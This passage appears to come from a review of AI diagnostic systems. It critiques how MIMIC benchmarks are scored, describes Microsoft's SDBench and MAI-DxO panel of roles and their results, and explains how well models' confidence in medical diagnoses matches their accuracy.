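Hager's team kept only the first result of each laboratory test, to simulate an untreated patient. They considered including later results, but thought that these might give conflicting signals and that the models then available reasoned poorly about time. It is also hard to match a sentence in a discharge summary, such as "became short of breath overnight", with the vital signs from that night, because MIMIC's curators removed dates and times from the summaries to protect patients' identities.

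Zeng and Zhang's intensive-care experiment used repeated measurements to forecast the need for a ventilator, not to rank diseases. Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, had a model manage four simulated emergencies in real time, using text, sound and images. They compared it with an expert emergency physician and with more than 14,000 attempts by medical students. The model stabilised the patients and solved complex cases. This is encouraging evidence that a current model can respond as a patient's condition changes, though simulations lack the copied notes, missing entries and faulty readings found in hospital records.

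### A hit rate of 97%

The highest accuracy reported on MIMIC-IV comes from Sarvari and Al-fagih (2025), in *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients*. Both work for Rhazes AI, a company that sells AI software to doctors. They gave 21 models the records of 1,000 hospital admissions and compared the models' diagnoses with the billing codes, which averaged 14.4 per admission. Under the stricter of two language-model judges, Google's Gemini 2.5 had the highest hit rate, 97.4%, and OpenAI's o4-mini the lowest, 91.8%.

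The hit rate is hits divided by hits plus misses, and it leaves out every diagnosis that the judge considered impossible to infer from the record. Some exclusions were reasonable, because the records lacked medical histories, physical examinations and heart tracings, and some codes, such as homelessness, aren't diagnoses. But for Gemini, the judge excluded 8,482 of the 14,403 codes, or 59%. Gemini's 5,767 hits were 97.4% of the remaining codes and 40% of all the codes.

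The exclusions also favoured the models. For each code, the judge first checked whether the model's answer covered it and, only if it didn't, whether the record contained enough evidence to infer the diagnosis. A lucky guess therefore counted as a hit, while a miss on an equally obscure diagnosis could be excluded. This is probably why the number of diagnoses counted as inferable ranged from 5,045 for o4-mini to 5,921 for Gemini, although the patients were the same.

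With the same prompt and settings, GPT-4o scored at least 99.3% when GPT-4 Turbo judged its answers, but 93.0% when GPT-4.1 did. GPT-4 Turbo accepted "chronic pulmonary disease" as covering a flare-up of asthma, for example, and sometimes counted unemployment as a correctly predicted diagnosis. No clinician checked the judges' decisions in this study. The score also didn't penalize wrong diagnoses, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms a doctor would have had to read.

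Gemini's most common misses were low potassium, low blood pressure, dehydration and low oxygen, several of which can be read directly from a laboratory result or vital sign. Sarvari and Al-fagih therefore gave GPT-4o a document with laboratory reference ranges, from which a search program retrieved the passages closest to each patient's data. The hit rate rose from 91.7% to 92.5%. For abnormal sodium and related disorders, it rose from 65% to 71%, an increase that could be due to chance.

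They reported the overall gain as statistically significant, but they pooled three runs on the same 1,000 patients as if each run were separate evidence. The same difference in a single run would not have been significant. The gain appeared only when the judge also received the reference ranges. Supplying the ranges is still sensible, because it is easy and laboratories use different ranges, but this experiment gives no reason to expect a large improvement.

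### Why discharge codes make a poor answer key

Hospitals assign diagnosis codes to bill for a stay. Schwethelm and colleagues counted an average of 12.4 codes per admission in MIMIC, compared with 3.3 diagnoses in the doctors' discharge summaries. An approximate comparison of the wording matched only 45% of the doctors' diagnoses to a single billed diagnosis. Many of the mismatches were differences in phrasing or grouping rather than real disagreements, but a program that scores a model against the codes can also fail to match diagnoses for these reasons.

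The codes cover the whole stay, including complications. If a patient comes in with a broken hip and catches pneumonia on the sixth day, a model that reads only the admission note will appear to have missed the pneumonia. The codes also include old conditions and minor abnormalities, so a model can get a high score by naming diabetes and anaemia while missing the disease that brought the patient to hospital.

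Grouping similar codes makes scoring more lenient but creates new errors. Sarvari and Al-fagih note that one common scheme puts type 1 and type 2 diabetes without complications in the same category, although confusing them would be a serious mistake. The same scheme separates early chronic kidney disease from kidney disease caused by high blood pressure.

The discharge summary is a better source because a doctor has written down which diagnosis was the main one. Hager's team included a patient only if the summary listed one of the four diseases first. They also removed patients whose opening history already named the disease, kept only the descriptive part of each radiology report and blanked out any other mention of the diagnosis. These precautions stop a model from copying the answer, but they favour clear-cut cases. Doctors also write the summary when they already know how the case ended.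 Schwethelm and colleagues warn that it may leave out distracting findings, rival diagnoses and the uncertainty doctors felt at the time, so a history taken from it can make the right answer clearer than it was in the notes on the day.

Brodeur and colleagues avoided most of these problems by having two physicians read every record in full. This is slow, which helps explain why they had 76 patients rather than thousands. The method still depends on what the hospital investigated. If nobody looked for a pulmonary embolism, the record won't show one, and a model that correctly suspects it will get no credit.

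## Can a model choose the next question or test?

Most of the studies so far gave the model a finished description of the case. Someone had already decided what to ask the patient, what to examine and which tests to order, and those decisions are a large part of diagnosis. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," says Dominic King, the head of Microsoft AI's health unit, in The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

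Early mistakes also do more damage when the model chooses the tests, because a wrong first diagnosis can lead it to skip tests that would contradict it. When the model is given a complete file, the contrary findings are in the text even if its first diagnosis is wrong.

### What a test is worth

A test is worth doing if at least one of its possible results would change what the doctor does. After the normal troponin, the patient with chest pain had about a 52% probability of aortic dissection. Suppose the doctor measures the blood pressure in both arms again. With the invented likelihoods from the earlier example, another difference between the arms would raise the probability to about 62%. Equal pressures would lower it to about 21% and move muscular pain to the top of the list. The doctor would order a CT scan of the aorta either way, because 21% is far too high to ignore for a disease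 that can kill within hours.

The scan is much more useful. If it detects 98% of dissections and gives a false positive in 2% of other patients (also invented figures), a positive result raises the probability of dissection to 98% and a negative one lowers it to about 2%. The doctor starts emergency treatment after a positive scan and looks for another cause after a negative one.

Decision theorists write this as a formula:

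value of a test = Σ P(*r*) × U(*r*) − U₀ − *c*

The sum runs over the possible results *r*. P(*r*) is the probability of a result, U(*r*) is the expected benefit of the best action after it, U₀ is the expected benefit of the best action without the test, and *c* is the cost and harm of the test.

The formula can be applied to the pulmonary embolism scan, using the benefits, harms and error rates from the test threshold example. At a probability of 5.4%, treating without a scan would do more harm than good, so the best action without one is to do nothing, and U₀ is 0. Scanning and treating only the patients with a positive result brings an average benefit of 2.2 units. Subtracting the scan's 0.5 units of harm leaves a value of 1.7. The value is −0.2 at a probability of 1.6% and zero at 2%, the test threshold.

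Researchers have built programs on this principle since the 1960s, starting with kidney disease. Few doctors adopted them, according to *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), because experts had to supply detailed probabilities linking findings to diseases. A language model has learned a rough version of that knowledge from its training text, but it may still order tests that only sound reasonable.

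### How SDBench works

Nori and colleagues at Microsoft built the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, or SDBench, to measure how well a model or a doctor gathers evidence. It turns 304 consecutive CPC cases, published between 2017 and 2025, into simulated encounters. Each starts with two or three sentences about the patient. In one, a 29-year-old woman is in hospital with a sore throat and a bleeding swelling near the tonsil, and antibiotics haven't helped. The model or doctor can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

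A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case report, including the diagnosis. It reveals a finding only when the player requests it, and it doesn't interpret results. It refuses vague requests such as "blood work" but returns numbers for a specific test such as a "complete blood count".

Players often ask for something that the published case doesn't contain. At first the gatekeeper answered "Not Available", but players could infer from this that they were on the wrong track, and it penalised sensible lines of inquiry that the original doctors hadn't followed. The gatekeeper now makes up a realistic result that fits the rest of the case, and the player can't tell it from a real one. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers, real and invented. They flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis.

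Each visit costs $300, however many questions the player asks before ordering tests. A program prices the tests by translating each order into US billing codes and looking up what one large health system listed for them in 2023.

A third model, the judge, scores the final diagnosis against the published one from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, which roughly means the patient's treatment would stay the same. The scale is stricter than the Bond score in one respect, because naming an unrelated disease alongside the right one lowers the score to 3. Physicians who graded 112 diagnoses disagreed with the judge's scores on only five, and they thought four of those scores were too strict.

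SDBench scores are not comparable with the earlier scores on CPC cases. In the 2025 preprint, OpenAI's o3 reached the right diagnosis in 78.6% of SDBench cases. When Buckley's team gave it the whole opening account of CPC cases, it put the right disease first in 60%. The SDBench score is probably higher partly because a model that suspects the right disease can order the decisive test and read the result, whereas CPC accounts usually stop before that test.

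The scoring also does not account for must-not-miss diseases. A player who orders a scan to rule out a clot pays for the scan and gets no credit for a negative result, while a player who never considers a clot loses only if the patient has one.

### One model in five roles

Microsoft's diagnostic system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator or MAI-DxO, is a set of instructions and programs around an ordinary language model. The model plays five doctors who discuss the case before each move:

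| Role | Task |
|---|---|
| Dr Hypothesis | Keeps the three most likely diagnoses in order and revises their probabilities after each finding |
| Dr Test-Chooser | Picks up to three tests that best separate the leading diagnoses |
| Dr Challenger | Looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it |
| Dr Stewardship | Suggests cheaper tests that give the same information and vetoes expensive ones that would add little |
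| Dr Checklist | Checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent |

The panel ends its discussion by deciding whether to ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. An optional budget tracker adds up the spending and shows the price of each proposed test, so that the panel can cancel the test.

Dr Challenger is meant to prevent premature closure, in which a doctor or model settles on a diagnosis too early. 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a report in Chinese on the version of the study published in *Science* in October 2026, describes a patient who had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and tooth loss. GPT-5 without the roles concentrated on nerve disorders, ordered one test after another and ended with a vague explanation involving several causes. A nerve disorder could explain the falls and weakness but not the bleeding gums,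 and Dr Challenger's job is to point out such mismatches. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding and tooth loss with the patient's earlier gastric bypass and low fruit intake. It ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

The 2025 preprint includes a full transcript of another case. A 63-year-old woman was short of breath and swollen, and had thickened tissue around her heart, her large blood vessels and the organs at the back of her abdomen. After 15 questions, Dr Hypothesis listed IgG4-related disease (an immune disorder that causes fibrous swellings), then Erdheim-Chester disease (a rare build-up of immune cells in the tissues), then lymphoma. The panel chose a blood test for IgG4, and Dr Test-Chooser added two inexpensive sets of blood tests. Dr Challenger warned that bone involvement would make Erdheim-Chester disease more likely, but agreed that the IgG4 test was quicker and cheaper.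 Dr Stewardship approved the order.

After the IgG4 level came back normal, Erdheim-Chester disease moved to first place and IgG4-related disease dropped to third. The panel then ordered a biopsy, a genetic test on the same tissue and X-rays of the leg bones. Dr Challenger noted that the biopsy could still show lymphoma, and that the X-rays would help to distinguish it from Erdheim-Chester disease. All three results supported Erdheim-Chester disease, the correct diagnosis.

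Asking a question is often the cheapest way to get information. In another case from the preprint, a patient hospitalised for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. The o3 model on its own suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and a recording of brain activity, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser and confirmed the answer with a blood test, at a cost of $795.

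The panel's short list, however, could leave out a dangerous but unlikely disease. Dr Hypothesis keeps only three diseases, and embolism came fifth in the chest pain example, so Dr Test-Chooser would have no reason to choose a scan for it. Dr Challenger or Dr Stewardship would have to bring it up, and neither has that task.

### The results published in October 2026

In the *Science* version, MAI-DxO ran on GPT-5. The table's accuracy figures for doctors come from International Business Times' *A New Microsoft AI Diagnosed 83% Of Complex Medical Cases* (2026), and its costs and model scores for the 304 NEJM cases come from 凤凰网.

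| | Correct diagnosis | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist physicians without references | 22% | – |
| Generalist physicians with references | 36% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| MAI-DxO | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |

The researchers also tested MAI-DxO on 325 emergency cases. It was right in 80% of them, and physicians were right in 47%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) describes these cases as more typical than the NEJM ones. They come from Beth Israel Deaconess's database of emergency records. The database covers about 425,000 stays between 2011 and 2019, according to Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues' *MIMIC-IV-ED* (2023).

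The 2025 preprint on MAI-DxO reported accuracy of up to 85.5% with o3, compared with 20% for doctors. The 85.5% came from running several panels on each case and having another panel choose among their answers.

### How much do the roles add?

Most of MAI-DxO's lead over the doctors comes from its underlying language model. On the NEJM cases, GPT-5 alone was 43 percentage points ahead of the physicians with references, and the roles added another 4.3 points, or 13 more correct cases out of 304. A gain of this size would be statistically significant only if the two versions differed in correctness on fewer than about 44 cases.

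The pattern is similar in the preprint, where the roles raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across models from several companies and weaker models gained the most. The gain of 3.3 points for o3 was not significant. The roles will probably add even less to stronger base models.

The roles had a much clearer effect on cost. They cut GPT-5's estimated spending by 35%, and the version with a budget spent about a quarter as much as GPT-5 alone while being slightly more accurate. The researchers told Reuters that work-ups cost less when MAI-DxO designs them than when doctors do. When the doctors had references, this was true only of the version with a budget. The standard version cost about $700 more per case than those doctors did. However, SDBench stops counting costs when the player commits to a diagnosis, so it leaves out the extra visits and tests a real patient would need after a wrong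 diagnosis. The doctors with references were wrong in 64% of cases.

The estimated cost also depends on how many tests a player orders at once. In the preprint, MAI-DxO was equally accurate on 56 cases whether it ordered tests in batches or singly, but ordering singly cost 21% less ($3,991 against $5,084) because each result could make the next test unnecessary. Nori and colleagues still used batches for the main results, reasoning that real patients shouldn't have to give blood and wait for results repeatedly.

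It is less clear which role matters. When the researchers reviewed cases where MAI-DxO and o3 disagreed, they found that o3 often kept its initial diagnosis, while the panel looked for contrary evidence and revised its diagnosis. They credited this difference to Dr Hypothesis and Dr Challenger. But the preprint compares only whole configurations, and none of its experiments removes Dr Challenger alone. Just telling the model to keep a ranked list might achieve much of the same effect.

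### Were the doctors a fair comparison?

In *AI vs doctors*, written when only the preprint was available, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected that the physicians had no textbooks or colleagues to consult and that 21 generalists were too few to support broad conclusions. Nori and colleagues had banned internet searches because the doctors could have found the published cases and their answers online.

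The *Science* version addresses the objection about references by adding doctors who could use textbooks and the internet. They were 14 points more accurate than the doctors who couldn't, so the ban had mattered, but they were still 47 points less accurate than MAI-DxO. If any of them found the published case, the true gap is even larger.

The doctors still worked alone, and most were general practitioners or general internists. In practice, a general practitioner who suspects a rare cancer refers the patient to a specialist rather than trying to identify the exact type. Nori and colleagues reply in the preprint that no single doctor could master all the specialties in these cases, and they ask whether AI should be compared with individual doctors or with whole hospital teams. That depends on the setting. A generalist working alone is a reasonable comparison for a rural clinic with no specialist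 nearby, but not for a large hospital, since the answer key for the NEJM cases consists of diagnoses that such a hospital eventually made.

The gap also depends heavily on the cases. On MIMIC cases, the AI agent MIRA led its panel of six physicians by only nine points. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* describes that panel as four residents, a radiologist and a specialist in blood diseases and cancer, so unusual experience hardly explains the small gap. Doctors do much better on diseases they regularly see.

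### Invented results and unusual patients

According to labels in the transcript of the Erdheim-Chester case, the gatekeeper made up 12 of its 21 answers, including the bone X-rays, the biopsy report and the normal IgG4 level that put the correct disease first. Of the three results that settled the diagnosis, only the genetic test on the tissue was real.

The gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis, so the results it invents will tend to support that diagnosis. This is partly realistic, because real tests usually point towards the disease too, but biopsies can miss the affected tissue and X-rays can be hard to read. The reviewers checked whether answers improperly gave away the diagnosis, but that doesn't show that the invented results were as ambiguous as real ones. The doctors used the same gatekeeper, so the problem affects their scores as well as the models', though it most helps players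 who already suspect the right disease and order the test for it. The absolute scores are therefore less trustworthy than the ranking of the players.

In the emergency cases, invented results could also hide a hospital's mistakes. If a model orders a scan for an embolism that the doctors missed, the gatekeeper will probably invent a negative result, because the record contains no sign of a clot.

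The NEJM cases include no healthy patients and none with a harmless complaint, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge. The scores therefore can't show how often MAI-DxO would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone who has a cold, or how much it would spend looking for one. The emergency set reduces this problem, and MAI-DxO's accuracy there was almost the same, which is reassuring. But the emergency cases resemble discharge summaries, which are written with hindsight, and patients who leave the emergency department without a clear diagnosis make poor test cases.

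Memorisation is a smaller worry. In the preprint, the researchers kept the 56 newest NEJM cases hidden until they had finished designing the system. Most of these cases appeared after the models' training data ended, and the AI systems tended to do slightly better on them than on the full set. Nori, Daswani and colleagues have published the code for *SDBench*, so other researchers can check the work. The emergency cases are available to researchers with approved access, while the NEJM cases require a licence.

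Prices are only a rough guide to the burden on patients. The dye in a contrast CT scan may harm someone with failing kidneys, but the scan costs the same as it does for someone with healthy ones. The benchmark also leaves out pain, waiting time and whether the hospital has the equipment. All of these belong in *c* in the formula for a test's value, so a system that minimises the bill may still choose the wrong test.

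### The planned study in Boston

These results have not yet affected any patient's care, and SDBench doesn't cover treatment. Microsoft plans a prospective study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which emergency patients will answer MAI-DxO's questions directly. Researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. Microsoft gave no start date when it announced the study in October 2026, according to EconoTimes.

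The study will test triage in the waiting room, which is a different task from SDBench. MAI-DxO will have to identify patients who can't wait, often before any laboratory results exist, and real patients forget things, misunderstand questions and may be too ill to type. Comparing its assessments with physicians' can show whether it can triage accurately under these conditions. Showing that it improves patients' outcomes would require another study, in which doctors act on its advice for some patients and not for others.

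## Does a model's confidence match how often it is right?

After every finding, MAI-DxO either orders another test or commits to a diagnosis, and the right choice depends on how likely its leading diagnosis is to be correct. A doctor reading a ranked list faces the same choice, and will probably stop looking sooner if the first diagnosis is listed at 90% than at 60%. The percentage is useful only if diagnoses given a 90% probability are right about nine times in ten.

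### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if, among all the answers to which it gives confidence *c*, the share that are correct is also *c*:

P(correct | confidence = *c*) = *c*

Calibration can only be judged over many answers. One wrong diagnosis at 90% proves nothing, because a calibrated model makes one such error in every ten. The simplest measure is overconfidence:

overconfidence = average confidence − accuracy

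A negative result means that the model is underconfident. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, however. Suppose a model gives 90% to half its answers and 50% to the other half, and is right 70% of the time in both halves. Its overconfidence is zero, although every number it gave was off by 20 points. The expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this by sorting the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and averaging the size of the gap in each bin:

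ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *n*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in bin *m* and *n* is the total. In the example, the ECE is 0.20. Small studies tend to overstate the ECE because chance differences between confidence and accuracy don't cancel out.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

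Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

A perfect Brier score is 0, and a model that always says 50% scores 0.25. Unlike the ECE, the Brier score also rewards a model for being more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Researchers measure this ability separately with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A model that assigns confidence at random has an expected AUROC of 0.5.

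A low ECE alone can be misleading. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports that a single correction factor removed most of the calibration error of Jais, an Arabic and English model. But the corrected confidence was close to the model's overall accuracy for almost every question, so it hardly helped to identify the wrong answers (AUROC at most 0.60).

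### A worked example

In a made-up example, a model lists possible diagnoses for each of 100 patients. It always gives the first diagnosis a 90% probability, but that diagnosis is right for 72 patients. Lower on each list, it gives pulmonary embolism a 1% probability, but five of the patients have one.

| | Stated | Actual | Gap | Error as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First entry | 90% | 72% | 18 points | 1.25 times too high |
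| Embolism | 1% | 5% | 4 points | 5 times too low |

The average gap is 11 points. If the developer corrects the first entry to 72% and leaves embolism alone, the average falls to 2 points and the model looks almost perfectly calibrated, but it still understates the risk of embolism fivefold. Studies that calculate the ECE only for the first entry would miss the embolism error.

The smaller gap can do more harm. With the earlier values of 49 for benefit and 1 for harm, the test threshold for embolism was 2%, so a doctor who believes the model's 1% estimate will scan nobody. Scanning all 100 patients would bring 245 units of benefit to the 5 with embolism and 95 units of harm to the other 95, so the patients lose a net benefit of 150 units if the doctor believes the model. Overstating the probability of the first diagnosis can also do harm by discouraging the doctor from considering others,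 but correcting it from 90% to 72% often wouldn't change the treatment.

The Brier score makes the imbalance worse because it squares the gaps. The error on the first entry adds 0.0324 to the score, and the error on embolism adds 0.0016, a twentieth as much. With a logarithmic score, which penalises a model according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the embolism error counts about a third as much as the first-entry error. Comparing the expected and actual numbers of cases for each dangerous disease, here one and five, is simpler still, though a small study may include no cases.

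### Words, numbers, token probabilities and rank

Models can express confidence in words, such as "probable" or "cannot exclude". These are easy to read, but comparing them with how often the model is right requires first deciding what probability each phrase stands for. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had to leave out 54 answers in which models hedged with phrases such as "maybe", because the team had no rule for scoring them.

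A model's stated confidence can be compared with how often it is right, but models often round the number. Michael's team asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to estimate probabilities. Models without a reasoning stage gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of answers, as people tend to do, while reasoning models did so in 61.1%.

Software can instead read the probabilities the model calculates for its tokens. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each candidate diagnosis and scales the results so that the candidates' probabilities total 100%. According to the paper, a large lead shows which diagnosis the model ranks first, not that the diagnosis is right. In the Arabic and English study, Qwen, a Chinese model, gave its answer a probability above 99% on 68.9% of the English questions, but only 65.6% of those answers were right.

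Studies disagree about whether token probabilities are better than the confidence numbers a model states. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that token probabilities had better Brier scores for every model it tested on US medical exam questions, though for GPT-4o the scores were close, at 0.09 for token probabilities and 0.10 for stated numbers. Michael and colleagues found that stated numbers were often slightly better calibrated. Their models reasoned in writing before they answered, which may explain why the results differ. Once a model has written "the answer is C" in its reasoning, it will give the token "C" a very high probability, however weak the reasoning was.

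Nobody can calculate the calibration of a list that only ranks diagnoses, like those from AMIE, because it doesn't show whether the first entry has a probability of 95% or 20%. Asking for a probability for each entry gives readers more information but creates more chances for error. *DDX-TRACE* (2026) asked models for four diagnoses with probabilities that total 100%, and found that the models often distributed the probabilities poorly even when the list included a plausible diagnosis.

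### Scoring a diagnosis by perplexity

Token probabilities can also be used to rescore a list that another model wrote. Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues, in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, gave a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a case description followed by "The final diagnosis is". They then measured how predictable each candidate diagnosis was as the next words. For a diagnosis *d* of *N* tokens *x*₁ to *x*_N after the case text *c*, the conditional perplexity score is:

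PPL(*d* | *c*) = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log P(*x*ᵢ | *c*, *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁))

A lower score means a more predictable diagnosis. A score of 40 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens.

Researchers scored the lists that GPT-4, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2 wrote in 2023 for 392 published case reports. Correct diagnoses had a median score of 43.3 and incorrect ones 133.3, but the two groups overlapped heavily and the AUROC was 0.666. When a list contained the correct diagnosis, that diagnosis scored better than the average wrong entry about nine times in ten, but better than every wrong entry only about a quarter of the time.

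Perplexity is a poor way to reorder a list of diagnoses. GPT-4 included the correct diagnosis in 340 of its lists and put it first in 214 of them (63%). Ranking by perplexity would have put it first in 82 (24%). The score partly measures how familiar a phrase is. In one case, the vague entry "infection" scored 30.7, not far behind the correct answer, lung inflammation caused by a cancer drug, at 19.0. A rare but deadly disease with an unusual name could score badly for reasons unrelated to the patient.

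### Rheumatology questions and cases

*Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, October 2026) compared models' confidence on easy and difficult rheumatology material. The easy material was 172 questions, in Spanish and English, from Spain's entrance exam for specialist training. The difficult material was a set of case vignettes, mostly published reports of rare rheumatic diseases and their mimics, each with 5 to 18 candidate diagnoses.

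GPT-6 Sol wrote out a probability for each option. The other models in the table returned probabilities without writing any text, as "decision models" do. The exam figures are for the English version, and the vignette figures cover the 52 cases whose options included the correct diagnosis.

| Model | Exam: confidence | Exam: accuracy | Vignettes: confidence | Vignettes: accuracy | Vignette answers at 90% or above |
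|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 98.8% | 99.4% | 81.4% | 76.9% | 23, all correct |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.4% | 97.7% | 70.3% | 63.5% | 22, of which 21 correct |
| Clef | 91.3% | 93.0% | 62.4% | 59.6% | 5, all correct |
| Jev | 91.9% | 91.9% | 65.9% | 50.0% | 13, of which 11 correct |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 93.4% | 86.0% | 73.0% | 40.4% | 15, of which 11 correct |

On the exam, GPT-6 Luna was underconfident by about 6 percentage points in English and 5 in Spanish. In each language, GPT-6 Sol gave 170 answers a probability of 90% or more, and all of them were correct. Its single error was one of the two answers below 90%. Microsoft-Decision-1 was overconfident by 7 points in both languages. In Spanish, it got all ten of the exam questions with the most confident errors (96.7% to 99.9%) wrong. Most of these questions were about which investigation or treatment to choose.

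The exam is a weak test of overconfidence in the best models, because a model that is right 171 times out of 172 can be overconfident by at most 0.6 points on average. The vignettes are a better test, and all five models in the table were overconfident on them, GPT-6 Sol by 4 points and Microsoft-Decision-1 by 33. Jev was overconfident by 16 points, although its confidence matched its accuracy exactly on the English exam. Good calibration on exam questions therefore doesn't carry over to cases, even within one specialty.

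GPT-6 Sol's 23 confident answers on the vignettes were also all correct. A hospital could in principle accept such answers and send the rest to a doctor, but a perfect score on only 23 answers is compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 86%.

In another 18 vignettes, none of the options was correct, yet six of the nine model configurations tested gave at least one of their answers a probability of 90% or more. When Madrid-García and colleagues added "None of the above", GPT-6 Sol never chose it. As in the Bayesian calculation, the probabilities cover only the diagnoses listed, so a doctor who types in four suspected diseases and asks for percentages creates the same problem.

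### Hard and unanswerable questions

In late September, two members of that team had tested GPT-6 Sol on four other sets, mostly larger and harder. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) found the model overconfident on all four, by 8 to 16 percentage points. On 915 difficult cases from medical journals, its average confidence was 90.8% and its accuracy was 82.4%. Answers with a confidence of 90% or more were right 91.1% of the time, so a confident answer still deserved some trust. The set's creators had removed cases that language models solved easily and based the wrong options on reasoning models' errors, so it probably makes models look worse than ordinary cases would.

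The largest set had 1,373 exam questions, including 277 with no correct medical answer among the options. Of those 277, 100 were about an organ that doesn't exist. GPT-6 Sol's average confidence was 97.3%, but its accuracy was 82.7%. It made 237 errors, 180 of them with a confidence of 90% or more. Judging by the accuracy figures, about three-quarters of the errors were on questions with no correct medical answer. It answered 94.6% of the other questions correctly. Much of its overconfidence therefore came from not recognizing when a question had no correct answer. Nobody had warned the models about such questions. In an earlier study, a warning of this kind made GPT-4o far more likely to choose "I don't know".

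Michael and colleagues found a similar pattern outside medicine. Across all their question sets, models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, but they were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and have long observed it in people.

The researchers asked models to guess a person's age at death from sex and minimum age, and to state the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. They varied that number to make the same task easier or harder, and calculated the true probability from US life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. When it could be off by 20 years, average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

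Part of this effect is almost automatic, because confidence that changes less than accuracy will be too high on the hardest questions and too low on the easiest. But it isn't inevitable. The five reasoning models averaged 53.5% confidence, compared with a true probability of 54.2%, and the correlation between the two was 0.94, versus 0.48 for the other models.

Difficulty may also explain why calibration differs between medical specialties. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 exam questions from each of 20 specialties. The ECE, averaged over the models, was 0.041 for skin diseases, where accuracy was highest, and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where accuracy was lowest and the models were overconfident. More accurate models weren't always better calibrated. Gemini 2.5 was second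 in accuracy but fifth in calibration, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was third in accuracy and best calibrated.

### Conflicting evidence

Nazzal's pilot study found marked overconfidence, but it is weak evidence. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, had to decide whether invented patients had Alzheimer-type decline or cognitive problems caused by depression. When moderate evidence for Alzheimer's came with conflicting signs of depression, 44.4% of the model's answers were right, while its average confidence was 72.8%.

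Those percentages come from nine answers, four of them correct, to three vignettes that were each worded three ways. With so few answers, the true accuracy could be as high as the stated confidence. Nazzal also singled out this result as the worst of 12 combinations. Over all 108 answers that could be scored, the same model was underconfident, with 93.5% accuracy and 78.4% confidence. GPT-5.5 made no errors on these cases, and its average confidence was 78.6%.

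The model's response to different kinds of uncertainty is more informative because it is based on all the cases. Missing information lowered its confidence by about 5 points, while conflicting information lowered it by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. A model with this weakness could stay confident when findings support different diagnoses. Counting repeated evidence twice, as in the chest pain example, can also cause false confidence.

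### Dangerous diseases

Miscalibration matters most for diseases that can kill, but there is little direct evidence on how well models are calibrated for them. Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, describe a diagnosis program for clinics in sub-Saharan Africa that runs offline on an ordinary laptop. Its model, which is tiny by current standards at three billion parameters, ranked the correct diagnosis first in eight of ten test cases and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.275. The researchers report that calibration was worst for critical diseases.

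Ten cases are far too few to measure calibration. Even a perfectly calibrated model that said 80% every time would have an ECE of about 0.10 on ten cases by chance, and more if its answers fell into several bins. The comparison by severity used the Brier score, which also gets worse when a model is less accurate. Aletheia was less accurate on critical diseases, so its worse score on them may reflect harder cases as much as worse calibration. The test cases also came from the same templates as most of the training data.

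Walusimbi and colleagues sensibly chose not to show the probabilities as the main result, since readers would take them literally. Their screen lists the diagnoses in rank order with a severity label, which keeps urgency separate from likelihood. But it also shows a bar proportional to each probability, so readers can still roughly estimate the unreliable number.

Models sometimes overstate danger. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, a language model estimated the risk of a serious loss of blood supply to the brain after a haemorrhage, and it tended to overestimate that risk in the later phases. It called patients low-risk much less often than the clinicians did, so it mislabelled fewer of those who went on to develop the complication, but it also raised more false alarms. Both effects came from greater caution rather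 than a better ability to distinguish patients who would develop the complication from those who wouldn't.

### Confidence that changes with the evidence

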